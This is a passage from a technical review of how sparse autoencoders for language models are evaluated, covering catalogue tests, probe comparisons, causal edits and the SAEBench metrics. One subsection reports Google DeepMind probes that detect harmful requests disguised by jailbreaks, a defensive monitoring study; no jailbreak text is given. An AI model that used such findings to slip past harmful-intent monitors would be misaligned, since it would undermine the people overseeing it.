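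The S latent would count as a good match in a catalogue test, but a high F1 is less reassuring than it looks because the latent's failures aren't random. If a dictionary had one latent for deception in general and another for deception about money, the general latent might fail to activate on the cases that involve money.

A poorly chosen L0 can also keep latents from matching known features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built activations from five known features, with two present on average and one correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five exactly. When they lowered L0 to 1.8, an SAE that started from the correct solution still learned to mix the correlated feature into the latents for the other four. In a larger example with about 11 features present at a time, they limited the SAE to 5 active latents. The mixed dictionary had a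 squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one, so selecting by reconstruction error would favor the wrong dictionary. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0, but the evidence from real models is indirect because nobody knows their true L0.

### Latents that miss their own concept

All these tests start with a concept and look for a latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, started with a latent instead. They collected 15 snippets of text on which it fires, had a language model write 10 similar ones, and measured the share of the new snippets on which the latent fired, which they call its sensitivity. The method needs no written description of the latent, so a bad label can't lower the score.

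They applied it to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents that scored as highly interpretable on an automated test, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new snippets, and 23 of these fired on a fifth or fewer. Such a latent could easily pass a test like the one for London boroughs, because its explanation comes from text on which it does fire.

The new snippets might have been bad imitations, so raters compared them with the originals without knowing which was which. They called 79% of the snippets that had failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from the originals, against 83% for genuine examples. Most of the failures therefore seem to be due to the latents rather than to bad snippets.

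Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven SAE designs. These averages exclude latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 snippets or that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. The exclusions removed 51% of latents at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, so the rare latents, which a bigger dictionary is supposed to add, are largely untested.

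A latent can have high sensitivity but low recall for a concept on someone's list. For example, the latent for lowercase L could fire on every lowercase example and have a sensitivity of 1, but miss half the words that start with L. In Claude 3 Sonnet, larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, but the sensitivity result shows that latents in larger dictionaries tend to be less reliable. This agrees with the higher absorption rates in wider SAEs.

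### Matching groups of latents to human labels

If a concept is spread over several latents, it makes sense to match it to a group of them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) does this for image models, using photographs of birds that people had labelled with attributes like "striped belly" and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. The procedure picks the latent that best matches a label, sets aside the images that latent accounts for, and picks the latent that best matches the rest. It repeats this until it has three latents or F1 stops improving.

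They also corrected for chance matches by subtracting the score that an untrained SAE gets from the same procedure, because that score rises with the number of latents. Groups matched the labels better than single latents did for all four SAE designs they tested. But every SAE scored well below a linear probe trained on the bird images, which suggests that groups of up to three latents recover only part of what the image model encodes about those images.

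A latent can match a label without responding to the attribute itself. For example, a latent for water might match "webbed feet" well. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain belly and with a striped one. From the plain picture to the striped one, the latents for "striped" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off. Their score is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the second. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

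With TopK SAEs on the bird images, matching improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the score on edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, the two scores were almost unrelated for groups of latents and negatively correlated for single latents. So at least some of the improvement in matching seems to come from latents that respond to something else in the picture. These dictionaries had at most 4,096 latents and described images, so it is an open question whether the same happens in large dictionaries for language models. Editing a picture also shows only what a latent responds to, not whether the image model uses it.

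### The objection that catalogues contain only what people thought of

A catalogue test can detect missing features only for the concepts on its list. An outside critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, distinguishes the probability that a latent is relevant when it fires from the probability that the SAE finds a feature, given that the feature is important. Coverage depends on the second probability. Catalogue tests estimate it for the listed concepts, and how well that estimate applies to other concepts depends on how the list was chosen.

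Karvonen and colleagues accept that their scores are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions" and that the properties they chose may leave out important strategic ideas, but they argue that the scores are still a useful new signal of quality. Their main evidence is that SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good by L0 and loss recovered, while the larger ones had better catalogue scores, as they had expected. Some of the gain in coverage could be luck, since the larger dictionaries have twice as many chances to match each property. But luck is unlikely to explain everything, because reconstruction also improved, and the reconstruction score uses separate games to choose the latents and to score them.

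This seems a good reply for comparing two dictionaries, because both are tested on the same list of concepts. It gives much weaker support to an absolute claim that a dictionary covers half of what the model represents.

The list can also use the wrong terms, as the black-and-white list did for Othello-GPT. One of the chess latents fires for a knight on e2 when it is Black's turn and for a knight on e7 when it is White's. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it may detect an opponent's knight one square from the opponent's back rank. A list organised by square would record two partial matches for what may be one concept. Karvonen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by testing only positions where White was about to move.

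Catalogues probably make dictionaries look better than they are in another way. People tend to list things with common names, and evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that these concepts are the most likely to have a latent. A list of the ten largest cities would give a higher score than a list of a thousand villages, even if the model represented them all. Researchers can correct for this by choosing names across a wide range of frequencies, as Templeton and colleagues did, but only for concepts that already have names.

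## What do large sets of classification tasks reveal about what is missing?

A dictionary with no latent for a concept may still represent it across several latents, and classification tasks can reveal this. Researchers collect texts with yes-or-no labels, such as tweets marked as hate speech or not, and train one probe on the model's activations and another on the dictionary's latents. If the first probe succeeds and the second fails, the dictionary may have lost the concept. Gao and colleagues used a set of probes in 2024 as one of their measures of SAE quality, and later researchers built larger sets with stricter comparisons.

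### What a gap between two probes means

The simplest measure is the AUC of a dense probe minus the AUC of a sparse probe on the same texts. Suppose a dense probe for French scores 0.99, the best single latent scores 0.80, and a probe on 16 latents scores 0.97. The gap falls from 0.19 with one latent to 0.02 with 16, so the dictionary has kept most of the information but spread it over several latents. If the gap stayed near 0.19 even when the probe could use every latent, the dictionary would be more likely to have lost the information.

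A probe on an SAE's latents can usually do no better than match a probe on the activations, which would be a gap of zero. The SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain any information about the text that the activation lacks. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), which defends SAEs, gives this as a reason why probes on latents tend to do worse than probes on activations.

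Latents can, however, make information easier for a linear probe to use. If the two features are stored as their difference, h = f₁ − f₂, then exactly one of them is on when h is 1 or −1, but not when h is 0. No single cutoff on h separates these cases. A linear probe can separate them using an SAE with one latent for positive values of h and another for negative values, because the two latents sum to 1 when exactly one feature is on and to 0 otherwise. A dictionary could therefore beat a dense linear probe on some tasks, and researchers have looked hard for such tasks.

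### 113 tasks on Gemma 2

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest search of this kind, using 113 binary classification datasets. Some of the tasks are to detect whether a text contains a phrase like "living room" or "credit card". Others are to classify whether a place is in Manhattan, whether a historical figure was a politician, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a headline ran on the front page. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long.

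They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activation on the last token at layer 20, where their baseline probes worked best. The Gemma Scope SAEs turned each activation into latents. To choose k of these, they computed a score for every latent i on the training texts:

sᵢ = | average of fᵢ on "yes" texts − average of fᵢ on "no" texts |

They kept the k latents with the highest scores and trained a logistic regression on them, which converts a weighted sum of their activations into a probability. If a latent averages 3.0 on French snippets and 0.2 on the rest, its score is 2.8. This rule can miss the pieces of a split feature. For example, a latent that fires with strength 10 on 2% of French snippets, and never on others, scores only 0.2. A less specific latent that averages 5.0 on French snippets and 4.5 on the rest scores 0.5, so it would rank higher.

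SAE width had little effect on probe performance, but a higher L0 and a larger k both improved it. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used the SAEs with the highest L0 at three widths (about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents), with k set to 16 or 128. They based these choices partly on test results, so any resulting bias should favour the SAEs.

For comparison, they trained five kinds of probe on the activations themselves:

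- Logistic regression on the whole activation.
- Logistic regression on the activation's principal components, the few directions along which activations vary most.
- K-nearest neighbours, which labels a text by the most similar training examples.
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.
- A multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network.

With this many methods, picking the SAE probe that scores best on the test set could make SAE probes look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows", in which each probing method is an arrow. For each task, they selected the method with the best AUC on separate validation data and recorded its test AUC. They did this first without SAE probes in the quiver, then with them. The change in test AUC measures how much a researcher would gain from adding SAE probes to the available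 methods.

Adding SAE probes to the available methods can also lower test performance. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, and an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. A researcher choosing by validation AUC would select the SAE probe and get a test AUC of 0.87 instead of 0.89. Something like this seems to have happened under standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples. The procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also trailed logistic regression when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two directly, so the selection procedure isn't the source of the negative result.

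### Scarce data, bad labels and new kinds of text

Kantamneni and colleagues hadn't expected SAEs to help much when data was plentiful. Their hope was that a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents would have less room to overfit, so its advantage would appear in harder conditions. They tested three:

| Condition | What they varied | Average benefit from SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | None |
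| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples labelled "yes" | None |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | None |

For label noise, Kantamneni and colleagues dropped the quiver because the validation labels were also corrupted, and compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe. In the scarce-data tests, the procedure often selected SAE probes, but this is weak evidence of their quality because many methods scored perfectly on the tiny validation sets and they broke ties in favour of the SAE. They repeated the standard test and these three on Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from another public collection, and again found no advantage on average.

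The fourth condition was a change in the texts between training and testing. It used eight shifted test sets, either newly built or borrowed. In three, the texts were translated into another language. In another three, historical names were altered or replaced with those of cartoon characters. The last two were deliberately difficult versions of grammar and entailment tests. SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression.

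One of these failures can easily be traced to a single latent, which detects the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on English and completely inactive on French. The dictionary might still have a separate latent for the French phrase that a selection rule based on English texts would not have picked. In that case, the gap would be in the probe rather than the dictionary. Training a new sparse probe on French examples would show whether such a latent exists.

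They also checked whether the SAE probes were relying on irrelevant latents. For three of the shifted tasks, they had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions sounded and removed the least relevant. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but didn't help on the third. These gains were much smaller than the drop in AUC from familiar to shifted texts, so irrelevant latents explain only a little of the failure.

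### Which tasks have the largest gaps?

Results for individual tasks can give some idea of what is missing, which an average over 113 tasks can't. Kantamneni and colleagues published individual results for part of the collection while responding to Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines on a bioweapons dataset. Bricken and colleagues had used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activity across all tokens in the text, instead of using only the last token.

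Max-pooling helped the SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues report that SAE probes beat a last-token baseline on 2.2% of tasks without pooling and on 19.6% with it. The SAEs' share fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use a probe with access to every token, which learns one vector to weight the tokens by relevance and another to detect the concept in them. They describe this sample as 60 datasets, but their table lists 46, and the three percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of 46. In a companion post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

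For coverage, it matters less how often SAEs win than how far they fall behind, since a dictionary that lost nothing could simply tie. On the last token, 128 latents from an SAE with an L0 of 408 trail the dense probe by an average of 0.015 over the 46 tasks. On 24 of them the two scores are within 0.01 of each other. These are the ten largest gaps on the last token:

| Task | Dense probe, last token | 128 latents, last token | Dense probe, all tokens | 128 latents, all tokens |
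|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 0.891 | 0.823 | 0.867 | 0.777 |
| Is a medical text about digestive diseases? | 0.618 | 0.563 | 0.655 | 0.686 |
| Does one sentence neither imply nor contradict another? | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.844 | 0.742 |
| Is a tweet hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.812 | 0.788 |
| Is a headline about Iran? | 0.991 | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Is A the answer to an arithmetic question? | 0.979 | 0.938 | 0.977 | 0.975 |
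| Is a described action morally acceptable? | 0.833 | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.784 |
| Does a tweet express sadness? | 0.710 | 0.672 | 0.777 | 0.746 |
| Is a place in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.872 | 0.805 |
| Is an answer about everyday physics correct? | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.903 | 0.790 |

Some of these gaps arise because the probes used only the last token. When both can use every token, latents do slightly better than the dense probe on headlines about Iran, so the dictionary has the information, and it was only weak on the last token. The same is true for the digestive diseases, and nearly true for the arithmetic.

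Five tasks keep a gap of about 0.05 to 0.07 even when each side's better result is used: paraphrase, the neutral sentence pairs, moral acceptability, Manhattan and everyday physics. All except Manhattan require a comparison or a judgement, and no particular word indicates the answer. In contrast, the last-token scores on "living room" and "credit card" differ by at most 0.002. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise conclude that latents fail to represent complex concepts.

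The pattern has exceptions. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, which also requires comparing two pieces of text, the last-token gap is only 0.016. On a test of common sense, the latents score 0.013 higher than the dense probe. Differences this small could be noise in the probing scores.

### When the texts or the labels mislead

A small gap is evidence of coverage only if the task tests for the concept it is named after. One latent, whose automatic description mentions mathematical and programming notation, had an AUC between 0.988 and 1.000 on four tasks, three of them about the topic of a news story. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute these scores to the length of the texts. A dictionary could therefore lack latents for all three news topics and still match the dense probe on these tasks.

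In a dataset for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's, a latent with an AUC of 0.82 fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a dense probe over millions of tokens of ordinary text and confirmed that it had also learned to use punctuation.

Wrong labels can distort the comparison in the other direction. On CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent for ungrammatical text had an AUC of 0.76. Many of its apparent mistakes were sentences like "He will can go", which the dataset labels grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority judgment differed from the original label on 25% of them. On that 25%, the latent matched the corrected labels considerably more often than logistic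 regression did. A dense probe may therefore appear to detect a concept better than any latent partly because it has learned the labelling errors.

### Five probes for one task

A gap on a particular task can arise because the dictionary has lost the information, because the information is spread over many latents, or because the dense probe relies on a shortcut. Training five probes on the same labelled texts could help separate these cases. The probes would be trained on the activation x, the reconstruction x̂, the error e(x), all the latents, and k latents, respectively. Kantamneni and colleagues trained the probes on x and on k latents, so the full set is a proposal and the interpretations below are inferences.

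Two equations connect the scores. A linear probe with weights w computes w·x and adds a constant. Because x = x̂ + e(x),

w·x = w·x̂ + w·e(x)

A researcher can therefore take a dense probe that is already trained and calculate how much of the difference between "yes" and "no" texts comes from the reconstruction and how much from the error. The second equation follows from the definition of the reconstruction as a weighted sum of directions:

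w·x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) (w·dᵢ) + w·b

Any linear probe on the reconstruction is thus also a linear probe on all the latents, with weights w·dᵢ. With enough training data, a probe on all the latents should do at least as well as one on the reconstruction. If it does worse, it has probably overfit, since a probe with a million weights can easily fit noise in a thousand examples.

| Result | Likely explanation |
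|---|---|
| High on the activation and the error, low on the reconstruction and on all latents | The dictionary lost the information |
| High on the activation, the reconstruction and all latents, low on k latents | The dictionary kept the information but spread it over many latents |
| High on the activation, but only until the researcher removes a suspected shortcut from the test texts | The dense probe relied on the shortcut |
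| Low on all five | The model doesn't represent the concept linearly at this point, or the labels are bad |

The probe on the error is the easiest to misread. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are slightly too small in norm, so the error contains a scaled-down copy of much of the activation. By using larger weights, a probe can detect a concept in that copy even if the dictionary has lost nothing. A high score on the error is therefore evidence of loss only when the probe on the reconstruction scores low.

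Detecting the shortcut in the third row requires a second test set, because a probe that uses the shortcut can score as well on ordinary test texts as one that has learned the concept. For the ChatGPT dataset, a researcher could give every text the same final punctuation and test again. If the dense probe's score dropped to that of the k latents, the original gap would not be evidence about the dictionary's coverage.

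Information spread over many latents can have several causes too. Splitting or absorption may have broken up a concept that the model stores as one direction. Or the model may never have stored the concept as one direction, and the probe may have combined many others to form it. Probes can't distinguish these cases, because a dense probe returns one direction in both.

### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

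In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran three of the five probes on a task that matters for safety, detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, even when a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals) disguises the request. They trained the probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with 4,046 examples, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some prompts contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

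The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on the new ones. A single latent couldn't fit the training set. Probes on around 20 latents fitted it and did well on further prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the new ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, that a few meaningful latents would generalise better than a dense probe, which has more capacity to learn accidental patterns.

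Selecting latents by the difference in average activity gave similar results to selecting them with a regression that sets most weights to zero, so the weakness of the first method doesn't seem to explain the failure here.

The reconstruction probe's AUC was only 0.002 below the dense probe's on familiar prompts but 0.048 below on the new ones. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the SAE discards relevant information. That seems likely, but the reconstruction may still contain what is needed to classify the new prompts, and the probe may have learned a different direction from the training prompts. One could check this by training the reconstruction probe on some of the new prompts and testing it on the rest. If it then matched the dense probe, the SAE would not have discarded the information.

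Smith and colleagues closed about half the gap by training the SAEs further on real conversations with the model. The original SAEs had learned from ordinary text formatted as user prompts. Adding the probe's own training prompts made no significant difference, though the results were noisy. A shortage of relevant text therefore explains some of the gap, but apparently not all of it.

They list four possible explanations, and guess that several are true at once:

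- Harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect dictionary would need many latents for it.
- The dictionary has the relevant concepts, but its latents capture them badly.
- Some of the relevant directions are missing from the dictionary.
- The dictionary represents accidental patterns in the training data just as well as the real signal, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the signal.

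Only the third is strictly a gap. The first and fourth could be true of a complete dictionary, so the result is weaker evidence about coverage than about usefulness.

Smith and colleagues did find the latents useful for checking their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, which probably also helped the dense probe.

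After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, at least for the short term. They still expected to use SAEs to investigate puzzling behaviour, but they no longer thought SAEs were likely to transform interpretability, and they speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They also became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on unfamiliar prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own tasks.

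### Are the learned directions wrong?

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, accept that SAEs do badly on these tasks but argue that researchers shouldn't settle for linear probes. Their argument uses compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a small number of measurements. Suppose a model has a million concepts, with 100 active at a time. To recover which concepts are active, a nonlinear method needs on the order of 100 × ln(1,000,000 / 100), or about 920, dimensions, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical activation with 4,096 dimensions is large enough for the nonlinear method but much too small for the linear one. These figures leave out constant factors, so they show only the rough scale of the difference.

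Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested unfamiliar combinations of familiar concepts. Suppose that in the training texts, French often appears with cooking but never with law. A probe for French could succeed partly by detecting cooking, and would then fail on a French contract. The researchers built artificial activations with this property, using between 50 and 10,000 known concepts, and tested each method on detecting one concept in combinations withheld from training.

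Because they knew the true directions, they could test the dictionary and the encoder separately. In place of the encoder they used FISTA, an algorithm that starts from zero and repeatedly adjusts all the latents for one activation until they give a sparse, accurate reconstruction. The main comparisons were:

- FISTA with the true directions classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly at every size, so the problem is solvable.
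- FISTA with an SAE's learned directions did not do meaningfully better than the SAE's own encoder.
- FISTA with directions from an older dictionary-learning method beat a linear probe by 92% to 83% with up to 500 concepts, but fell behind it in larger problems, where this method also learned poor directions.

The second comparison matters most for coverage because it shows that replacing the encoder didn't help. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore conclude that the main fault is in the directions, many of which point substantially away from the true ones. Training the SAEs on more data didn't fix the problem. Their conclusion agrees with Engels and colleagues' finding on real activations that a better search over the same directions reduced the unexplained variance by only a few percent.

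There is much less evidence from language models. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma 2 2B, the older dictionary-learning method with FISTA averaged 95.8% accuracy, a linear probe on the activations 95.6%, and a TopK SAE 94.6%. The dictionary-learning method beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. However, it differs from the SAE in both its directions and its way of choosing latents, so this comparison can't show which difference matters. The test texts also came from the same sources as the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so their explanation for the failures on shifted data is untested on a real model.

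Their theory also predicts that linear probes will fail on new combinations of concepts, but in the harmful-intent experiment the dense probe was almost perfect on new jailbreaks. Perhaps those prompts didn't combine concepts in the way the theory requires, or Gemma represents harmful intent strongly enough that interference doesn't matter. There is little evidence so far that linear probes fail as badly on real models as they do on the artificial data.

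### Known and unknown concepts

Every task in these studies uses a concept that somebody has already named and labelled. Peng and colleagues argue that such tasks are the wrong way to judge the value of SAEs, because researchers who know the concept can train a probe for it directly. The advantage of an SAE is that it produces a list of candidate concepts without researchers having to specify them first.

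Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" when the researcher can't say in advance that it will answer the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher who wants to know which qualities of a headline attract readers could search an SAE's latents for those that predict clicks, and might find "surprise" among them without having thought to test it. Peng and colleagues point out that most of the positive results for SAEs involve unknown concepts, while the negative results involve concepts chosen beforehand, as in a separate test by Wu and colleagues of detection on 500 concepts. Peng and colleagues allow that SAEs may also improve at detecting known concepts, and cite some recent successes.

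This is a good reason not to dismiss SAEs for losing to logistic regression. Their gaps still matter, though. A search for unknown concepts can succeed with a very incomplete dictionary. If ten latents predict clicks, the researcher has learned ten useful things, however many the dictionary missed. Gaps are also harder to notice in this kind of work. If the dictionary has no usable latents for sarcasm, sarcasm won't appear among the candidates, and only a researcher who already suspected it mattered would think to train a dense probe for it.

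## What do tests that change the model's internals add?

Probes can detect information that a model never uses. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose an activation holds the same number X twice, as (X, X), and the model computes its output from the second copy only. A probe on the first copy predicts the output perfectly, but changing that copy doesn't affect the output.

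Now suppose that X is never negative and that a dictionary for this model has a single latent, which points along the first copy. The latent's activity always equals X, so the dictionary would pass any classification test about X. But the copy that the model uses is in the reconstruction error. Researchers can discover that the dictionary missed the cause of the behaviour only by changing the activation and watching the output.

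*Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied this idea to language models by removing information. If a model uses parts of speech to predict words, removing that information from its activations should make its predictions worse. The simplest way to do this, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is to find the direction a probe uses and delete the activation's component along it. Deleting any direction may do some damage, so the full procedure, described in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), also removes the same amount of random information for comparison. It then adds the real information back to see if performance recovers. *Amnesic Probing* mainly found that a high probing score doesn't mean the model uses the information for its main task.

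A dictionary lets researchers change the model's internals one latent at a time. Ablation sets a latent's activity to zero or to its average. Steering adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation. Patching copies in values from another prompt.

### One task in detail

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tested dictionaries on indirect object identification, a task whose mechanism was already fairly well understood. In this task, the language model GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads (parts of the attention sublayers) responsible. Some heads detect which name occurs twice and where, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

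Makelov and colleagues described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John), and which of the two comes first. They then built a supervised feature dictionary, meaning one made from labelled prompts rather than learned without labels. It has a vector for every value of every attribute:

u(object = Mary) = average activation when the object is Mary − average activation over all prompts

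The dictionary approximates an activation as the overall average plus the three vectors that apply to the prompt. It contains the relevant concepts by construction, so it shows roughly what an SAE could achieve. If it scores well and an SAE doesn't, the fault is probably in the SAE rather than the test.

They measured behaviour by D, the log-probability of the right name minus that of the repeated name. D averages about 3.3, so the model typically makes the right name about 27 times as likely as the repeated one.

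To test whether a dictionary's reconstructions are sufficient for the task, they replaced the original activations with the reconstructions and divided the new D by the old one. If D fell from 3.3 to 3.0, the score would be 0.91.

To test whether the reconstructions are necessary, they took them out and kept only the average activation plus the reconstruction error. If the error contains nothing the task needs, the model should now do as badly as it does with the average activation alone:

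necessity = 1 − |D_error − D_average| / |D_original − D_average|

Suppose D is 3.3 with the original activation, 0.3 with the average activation, and 0.9 with the average plus the error. Necessity is then 1 − 0.6/3.0, or 0.8, because the error, which is the part the dictionary left out, restores a fifth of the effect. This directly tests for gaps that affect behaviour, and it doesn't depend on the three attributes because it treats the reconstruction as a whole.

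The supervised dictionary did well on both tests, and so did ReLU SAEs trained only on prompts from the task. ReLU SAEs trained on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages, did not. Makelov and colleagues suspect the training text explains the difference, which would fit O'Neill and colleagues' results with medical SAEs.

They also tested whether the latents allow targeted edits, such as changing only the indirect object, from Mary to Mike. With the supervised dictionary, they subtracted Mary's vector and added Mike's. An SAE may have no single latent for Mary, so they searched for at most two latents to remove or add that would bring the activation closest to the one the model has when the prompt contains Mike instead. They counted an edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same name as it did with that real activation patched in.

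A useless dictionary that doesn't separate the three attributes could pass this test. If it had one latent for every combination of attributes (about 100,000), swapping one latent for another would overwrite the whole activation, so every edit would succeed. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

The ReLU SAEs were much worse at edits than the supervised dictionary, even when trained on the task, and those trained on general text were worse still. Two newer designs, gated and especially TopK SAEs, were competitive with the supervised dictionary when trained on the task. They came closest to it when the search could use any active latents, rather than the latents that best matched the names by F1 score. An SAE with random, frozen directions did much worse, so the learned directions accounted for some of the performance.

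The conditions favoured the successful SAEs, which had trained only on sentences that follow this template. The TopK SAE also used three latents per activation, the same number as the supervised dictionary. The study shows that an SAE can capture the causes of a behaviour when someone trains it for that behaviour. A safety monitor would more likely use a dictionary trained on general text. The SAEs trained that way did poorly, although all those tested had the older ReLU design. To extend the method to a new task, someone also has to find out which attributes the model uses on that task.

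### The eight metrics of SAEBench

SAEBench lacks this detail but is faster and broader. Karvonen and colleagues used it to score over 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The benchmark has eight metrics in four groups. The last column below is an assessment of what each metric can reveal.

| Group | Metric | What it measures | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
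| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from reconstructions | Coverage |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | How well a few latents classify a known concept | Coverage |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | How much of a first-letter concept other latents have taken over | Both |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | How well a language model can predict when a latent fires from a description of it | Neither |
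| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing latents for one concept frees a classifier from it | Both |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing latents for one class harms only that class's probe | Both |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one fact about an entity and leaves others alone | Separation |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes one area of knowledge and spares others | Separation |

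SCR starts with a classifier that has learned to predict profession largely from gender. Karvonen and colleagues train it on short biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. Suppose the classifier adds 2 for a man, −2 for a woman, 1 for a professor and −1 for a nurse, and answers "professor" if the total is positive. It is right about every training biography, but only half the time on a balanced set that also contains female professors and male nurses. A female professor, for example, gets −2 + 1 = −1, so the classifier labels her a nurse.

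Next, they train a separate probe for gender, use it to pick the latents that contribute most to gender (20 in the main results), and set those latents to zero. If the latents carry all the information about gender and nothing else, the female professor's total becomes +1 and the classifier gets her right. If they carry only 40% of it, her total is −1.2 + 1 = −0.2, and the classifier is still wrong. The other 60% could be in other latents or in the reconstruction error, which Karvonen and colleagues add back after the edit. A gap in the dictionary can therefore lower the score, which is

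SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_best − A_before)

Here A is accuracy on the balanced set, and A_best is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 0.62 to 0.85 and A_best is 0.95, SCR is 0.70. The shortfall of 0.30 could come from incomplete coverage (some information about gender survived) or poor separation (the zeroed latents also carried information about profession), and SCR doesn't distinguish between them.

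TPP extends this to several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists. For each class, Karvonen and colleagues zero the most relevant latents and measure how much the accuracy of every class's probe drops. The score is the average drop for the targeted class minus the average drop for the others. If zeroing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 0.30 and every other probe's by 0.02, the dentist class contributes a difference of 0.28 to the average.

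RAVEL tries to change one fact in the model's answers about an entity while preserving the others, for instance by making it place Paris in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French. The procedure encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", learns which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and lets the model complete sentences about Paris with the edited activation. The score averages the success of the intended change and the preservation of other facts. An edit that changed nothing would in principle score 0 for the change and 1 for preservation, so an average of 0.5 is less impressive than it sounds.

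For unlearning, researchers look for latents that fire often on a corpus of hazardous biology and rarely on Wikipedia. They force these latents to a negative value whenever they fire, then record how far accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology. They count only settings that keep accuracy above 99% on unrelated questions that the model could originally answer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that steering a few latents can change behaviour even when a concept is spread over many. Success at unlearning or RAVEL is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary covers the whole concept. Setting latents to zero, as in SCR and TPP, is a stricter test because it removes a concept only if researchers have found all the latents that carry it.

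SCR and TPP measure how editing an activation affects a probe, and never run the edited activation through the rest of the model. A dictionary could therefore do well on SCR even if its only gender latents represented a copy of the gender information that the model doesn't use, as long as the probe also used that copy. The score wouldn't show what the model uses. Of the eight metrics, only loss recovered, RAVEL and unlearning involve the model's own output after its activations are changed.

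### Better reconstruction, worse separation

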